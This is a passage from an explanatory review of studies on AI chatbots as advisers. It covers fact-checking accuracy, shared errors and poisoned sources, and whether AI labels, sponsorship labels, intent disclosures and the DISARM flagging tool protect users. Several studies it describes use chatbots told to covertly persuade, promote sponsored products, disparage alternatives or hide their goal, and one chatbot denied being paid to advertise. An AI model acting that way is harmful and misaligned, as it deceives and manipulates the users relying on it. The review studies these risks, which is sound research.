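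| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants' trust shifted with the verdict, whether or not it was right. For true headlines, a wrong verdict moved them about as far as a correct one, though they resisted wrong verdicts on false headlines somewhat better. Nearly all the replies cited sources, so participants usually had links they could have opened.

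The chatbots did more good than harm because they were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. They had instructions to consult human fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, and He and colleagues note that general-purpose chatbots may be less accurate. A chatbot could also have an excellent fact-checking record and still mislead users about its owner.

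People accepted correct verdicts from chatbots on the other side of politics almost as readily as from chatbots on their own side. But when a true headline went against people's politics, a chatbot from the other side raised trust less than a moderate one did. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Users who want confirmation can therefore find a chatbot that is likely to give it, even if they would have believed a different one.

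How much a user learns when two assistants agree depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that each is wrong on 20% of questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

4 / (64 + 4) = 6%.

Now suppose that the second assistant repeats three quarters of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because both learned from similar data. Both are then wrong 15% of the time and both are right 75% of the time, so the chance that an answer they agree on is wrong becomes

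15 / (75 + 15) = 17%.

That is hardly better than the 20% chance with one assistant. Poisoned sources could have the same effect, because two honest assistants from different companies may find and rely on the same planted page. Pasting the first assistant's answer into the second can also create shared errors, since the second then starts from the facts the first one selected.

### Independence, omissions and timing

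Documents, like a second AI, can fail to provide an independent check. A comparison site that earns a fee from a savings provider isn't an independent check on a chatbot that promotes that provider. The provider's own fee schedule isn't independent either, but if it is part of the contract, the provider has to charge the listed fees, and a chatbot can't reword the schedule in reply to the saver's doubts.

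An independent source is still of little use if she asks it only about what the assistant told her, because any honest source will confirm that B has the lower management fee. She will learn more by asking what each provider would pay out to someone who invests 50 a month, without mentioning the recommendation. That answer depends on the commission as well as the management fee, so an honest and competent source has to include the commission, even if she has never heard of one. Asking this way also avoids some of the confirmation bias seen among the freelancers, who looked for evidence about an answer they had already read.

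It is less certain whether the evidence has to come before the advice. Recchia and colleagues had people do their research after reading GPT-4's answer, and Choi and colleagues measured how people revised a decision they had already made, so neither study shows how the same people would have done with the evidence first. Two freelancers who never saw an AI answer scored well, but this only hints that the order matters. Swaroop and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. Under time pressure, their participants followed fewer poor recommendations if they had given their own answer before seeing the AI's, though they had not received any extra evidence.

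Late corrections can also succeed, as the AI rebuttals did in the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues. Those rebuttals addressed the claims that had misled people, which a fee schedule doesn't do. A schedule lists B's commission but doesn't explain what is wrong with the argument that the management fee matters more because it also applies to growth. A saver who accepted that argument could read the schedule and still prefer B.

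Checking early also matters for purchases because a correction may come after the user has signed. If the saver works out before opening the chat that A leaves her with 47.04 and B with 45.54 for each payment, a chatbot promoting B has to talk her out of a result she already has. It might succeed, as GPT-4.5 did with many of the confident students in the study by Jones and colleagues, but those students couldn't look anything up, whereas she can redo the sum.

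## Does it help to tell users what the assistant is trying to do?

If the saver thinks the chatbot is on her side, she has little reason to redo the sum. A disclosure could give her one, but disclosures vary in detail. The simplest only label the chatbot as an AI, while the most detailed explain how the remark about B's low management fee draws attention away from the commission.

### Learning that it is an AI

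Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before this requirement began to apply, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion.

They gave each of 1,500 British adults one of 60 policy proposals, mostly ones on which AI had been especially persuasive in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that argued for their proposal on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, relied on facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

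One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both labeling the chatbot as an AI. Support for the proposal rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

Of the participants shown the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those shown no label wrongly remembered one. Labels may be more useful in a social media feed, where readers often can't tell who wrote a post.

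Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found much the same with personal advice in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Their 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A banner identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on participants' trust in it, how right they thought they had been, or their willingness to repair the relationship.

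### Learning that a recommendation is sponsored

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books they saw counted as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

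Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The table shows the average score.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
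| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to promote them more than doubled the share of people who chose one, to 61.2%. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were on average as good as the rest, and people who chose one did not necessarily choose badly.

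Participants in the fourth group were warned at the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and labels showed which ones. They chose a sponsored book 5.7 percentage points less often than participants who had no warning or labels, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Going by the reported standard errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. Even a 12.5-point reduction would undo only a little over a third of the 34 points that persuasion added. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because the researchers ran the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one.

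The "Sponsored" labels warned people about the chatbot's praise for sponsored books, but not about how it played down the others. It wrote roughly 65 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often described unsponsored books flatly or with caveats. The flat descriptions and caveats predicted people's choices better than anything the chatbot did to praise the sponsored books. The models also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

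Some people also miss the label. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 Americans use a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a cover letter. Some saw no adverts, some saw unlabelled adverts in the answers, and some saw similar adverts with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. About half of those shown the link didn't notice it, and at most four people clicked it.

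People rated the GPT-4o chatbot as more credible and helpful when it included unlabelled adverts than when it had none. Some mistook the advertising links for sources. Labelled adverts got lower ratings than unlabelled ones. These differences are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people per model, but they suggest that operators that disclose their adverts may look less trustworthy than those that hide them. If so, operators have little reason to disclose adverts unless the law requires it.

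About 18 people asked the chatbot about the adverts or told it to remove them, far more than clicked the link. *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation of the study, therefore recommends putting advertising controls inside the chat. It also recommends limits on adverts in sensitive areas such as health. But a chatbot may give a false account of its own adverts. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

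### Learning that the assistant aims to persuade

The third group in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw the AI label, the position that the chatbot would argue for, and the start of its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. Their card also explained that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions to persuade them. During the chat, a banner reminded them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

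Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. The rise was 6.8 points smaller than in the group with only the AI label (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who initially viewed the proposal unfavourably didn't benefit noticeably more or less than others.

According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Article 50 requires only the AI label. They modelled the fuller disclosure on an EU regulation about political advertising, which requires adverts to carry a label and name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to target people, it must also explain how it selected them. That regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots.

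The card disclosed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Much of the effect may have come from learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose. On the other hand, participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. If some would otherwise have refused to talk to it, the disclosure could protect more people in practice.

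### Flagging manipulation message by message

The most specific disclosures come from DISARM, a chat interface that flags manipulative messages and explains them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a test with 488 Americans, who each sought advice on one of eight topics they were relatively unsure about. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. It could use the tactics in Shen and colleagues' PUPPET taxonomy.

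All participants sent between seven and ten messages, and 238 of them used DISARM. After the assistant's third reply, DISARM interrupted these users with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and tagged earlier replies that had used a tactic. From then on, it added a small tag to each new manipulative reply. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, and an explanation of how it might influence them and which hidden incentive it might serve.

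They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, which showed what share of the replies had used a tactic, the incentives behind them, and what a healthier assistant would have done. An earlier version had a detailed panel beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried that version found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it. They paid more attention to tags on the messages.

Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the assistant was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, which is 12 points (78%) less. After accounting for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 16.3.

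Although the average shift in the DISARM group was close to zero, many people moved a long way in one direction or the other, and the standard deviation was 22.6 points. The group's confidence in their beliefs also rose by about 11 points, the same as in the group without DISARM.

The researchers then classified all 1,927 messages that the DISARM users sent. A few messages fell into more than one category.

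| What the user's message did | Share of messages | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% | +0.28 |
| Argued with the advice | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirected the assistant or set limits | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Challenged the assistant's motives | 4.6% | −0.08 |

Users who argued with the advice mostly attacked its logic or explained why it didn't suit their circumstances. They asked for sources or proof in only about 1% of all messages. Users who redirected the assistant asked for other options or more specific suggestions, or told it to stop pushing something. Users challenged the assistant's statements roughly six times as often as its motives.

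These figures don't show that DISARM made people push back, because the researchers didn't classify the other group's messages. Also, the first three messages in an average eight-message conversation came before the warning. People who resisted more tended to be less influenced, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

DISARM may look more protective than it would be in practice, because the assistant had instructions to back off when a user resisted. Users who objected because of the warning may therefore have faced less pressure afterwards. A different assistant might argue harder, as GPT-4 did when the consultants in Kellogg's study questioned it.

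### What DISARM had to know

DISARM could explain the manipulation because it had access to the assistant's plan. Before each reply, the assistant chose whether to use a tactic and which incentive to serve, and DISARM's tags and explanations came from those choices. An operator with a hidden objective is unlikely to share such a plan.

The researchers also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between an AI classifier and the human labels was 0.01 to 0.11. The 78% reduction therefore shows how much a tool with almost perfect information could help, and nobody has yet built a detector that could replace access to the assistant's plan.

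A weaker detector would miss some manipulative replies, and the absence of a tag could reassure the user. It would also flag some honest replies, which could teach people to distrust good advice or to ignore the tags. If its errors were independent, even a detector that flagged 5% of honest replies would raise at least one false alarm in 34% of honest conversations with eight replies (1 − 0.95⁸).

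The intent disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also depended on the chatbot's real instructions. They point out that an operator could misreport the chatbot's purpose, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Users can notice an attempt to influence them and still go along with it. In the book experiment, the warning and labels nearly doubled the detection score but had little effect on what people chose. Even the higher score, 35%, is surprisingly low for people who could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed which books were sponsored without connecting this to what the chatbot was telling them.

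After the experiment, the researchers explained the promotion and identified the sponsored books. Participants could then change their earlier choice between keeping their book and taking $1. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels. The full explanation seems to have given that group information that the labels hadn't.

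Hiding the intent made the chatbot harder to detect but less persuasive, largely because it praised and disparaged books less. An operator that wants to avoid detection may therefore have to accept less influence, though the chatbot that hid its intent was still much more persuasive than the neutral one.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested two banners warning people about flattery. One warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the other added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Both reduced trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them.

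That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The warnings reduced trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They also reduced people's belief that they had been right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09, which isn't much smaller but could be due to chance. The confidence intervals for those two estimates extend to reductions of about 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers chose in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely, but not a small one.

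With DISARM, people's trust in the assistant's intentions fell more than their intention to act on its advice (0.84 standard deviations compared with 0.52). Disclosure can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Sunita Sah and colleagues in which, after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people felt more pressure to follow the advice even though they distrusted it. A customer may worry that refusing would look like an accusation, but this worry seems less likely with a chatbot.

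Users can also resist manipulation without noticing it. If the saver does the sum and picks A, she has resisted the chatbot, even if she thinks it made an honest mistake.

### Resistance or general distrust

When users move less towards the assistant's position, they may have recognised weak arguments, or they may have stopped listening to good ones too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants stayed engaged when they knew the chatbot's aim. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0) and reported looking for flaws in its arguments more than those who saw only the AI label. But they may have resisted sound evidence along with misleading evidence, and changes in their policy opinions can't show whether they did.

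They also thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. That reaction may be fair when a campaign hides its aim. But a health agency that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might provoke the same reaction, and people could then ignore accurate advice.

DISARM users rated the assistant worse on every measure. They thought it was less ethical, reliable and capable, and that its advice was less accurate and helpful. These judgements were reasonable, because the assistant had been trying to mislead them. The experiment didn't include an honest assistant, so it didn't test whether DISARM would also reduce trust in good advice.

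Trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups, but the researchers measured it after telling everyone about the manipulation. Most of the fall therefore can't be due to DISARM alone. Only the belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell significantly further among DISARM users.

The savings experiment by Greubel and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much general distrust could harm users. Suppose a warning made savers ignore the neutral chatbot and choose as well as people who had no advice. The share choosing well would rise by about 29 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the worse provider and fall by about 24 when it promoted the better one. The warning would therefore help overall only if the chatbot promoted the worse provider more than about 45% of the time. If it did so 10% of the time, the warning would reduce the share choosing well from 82%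 to 64%.

A small change to that experiment could show whether disclosure helps people resist manipulation or only makes them distrust the chatbot. Half of the savers would see the chatbot's instructions, and a random draw would still decide which provider it promoted. If disclosure helped people judge the advice, more of them would choose the better provider when the chatbot promoted the worse one, with little drop when it promoted the better one. If disclosure only made them distrustful, more would choose the better provider in the first case but fewer would in the second.

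### Why some disclosures worked better

The two disclosures that clearly reduced influence, the intent card and DISARM, were more specific than the AI label and the warnings about flattery. Users learned what the assistant wanted them to believe and how it was trying to persuade them. Vague information about an adviser's interests may be easy to ignore. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, savers followed advice from a chatbot presented as their bank's about as often as advice from a neutral one.

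But specificity can't be the whole explanation, because the "Sponsored" labels showed exactly which books the chatbot was promoting. Visibility doesn't explain the difference either. A link can't protect the half of users who miss it, but nearly everyone remembered the AI label that had no effect.

Another likely reason is that only some participants had an alternative to the advice. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case for a policy can keep the opinion they started with, which counted as success in those experiments. Participants in the book experiment had to choose something, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online, so even those who distrusted the chatbot had little other information to use.

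Flattery poses a different problem because a user who discounts the chatbot's opinion is left with their own, which the chatbot was supporting. To resist the flattery, they need to doubt their own opinion, and a warning about the chatbot gives them only a weak reason to do so.

Timing might matter too, but none of these experiments tested the same disclosure at different times. People saw the intent card before the conversation. DISARM's first notice came after three replies and still had a large effect, perhaps because users could recognise the tactics in messages they had just read.

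The stakes were low in all of these experiments. When participants could swap their chosen book for $1, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Many of them apparently didn't care much which book they got, so a "Sponsored" label gave them little reason to look further. The same label next to a pension might make people more careful, or it might do nothing if they couldn't compare the pensions themselves.

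If a disclosure named B as the promoted provider and included both fee schedules, the saver would have a reason to compare the fees and the figures she needed to do it. None of these experiments combined a disclosure with evidence that users could check this way.
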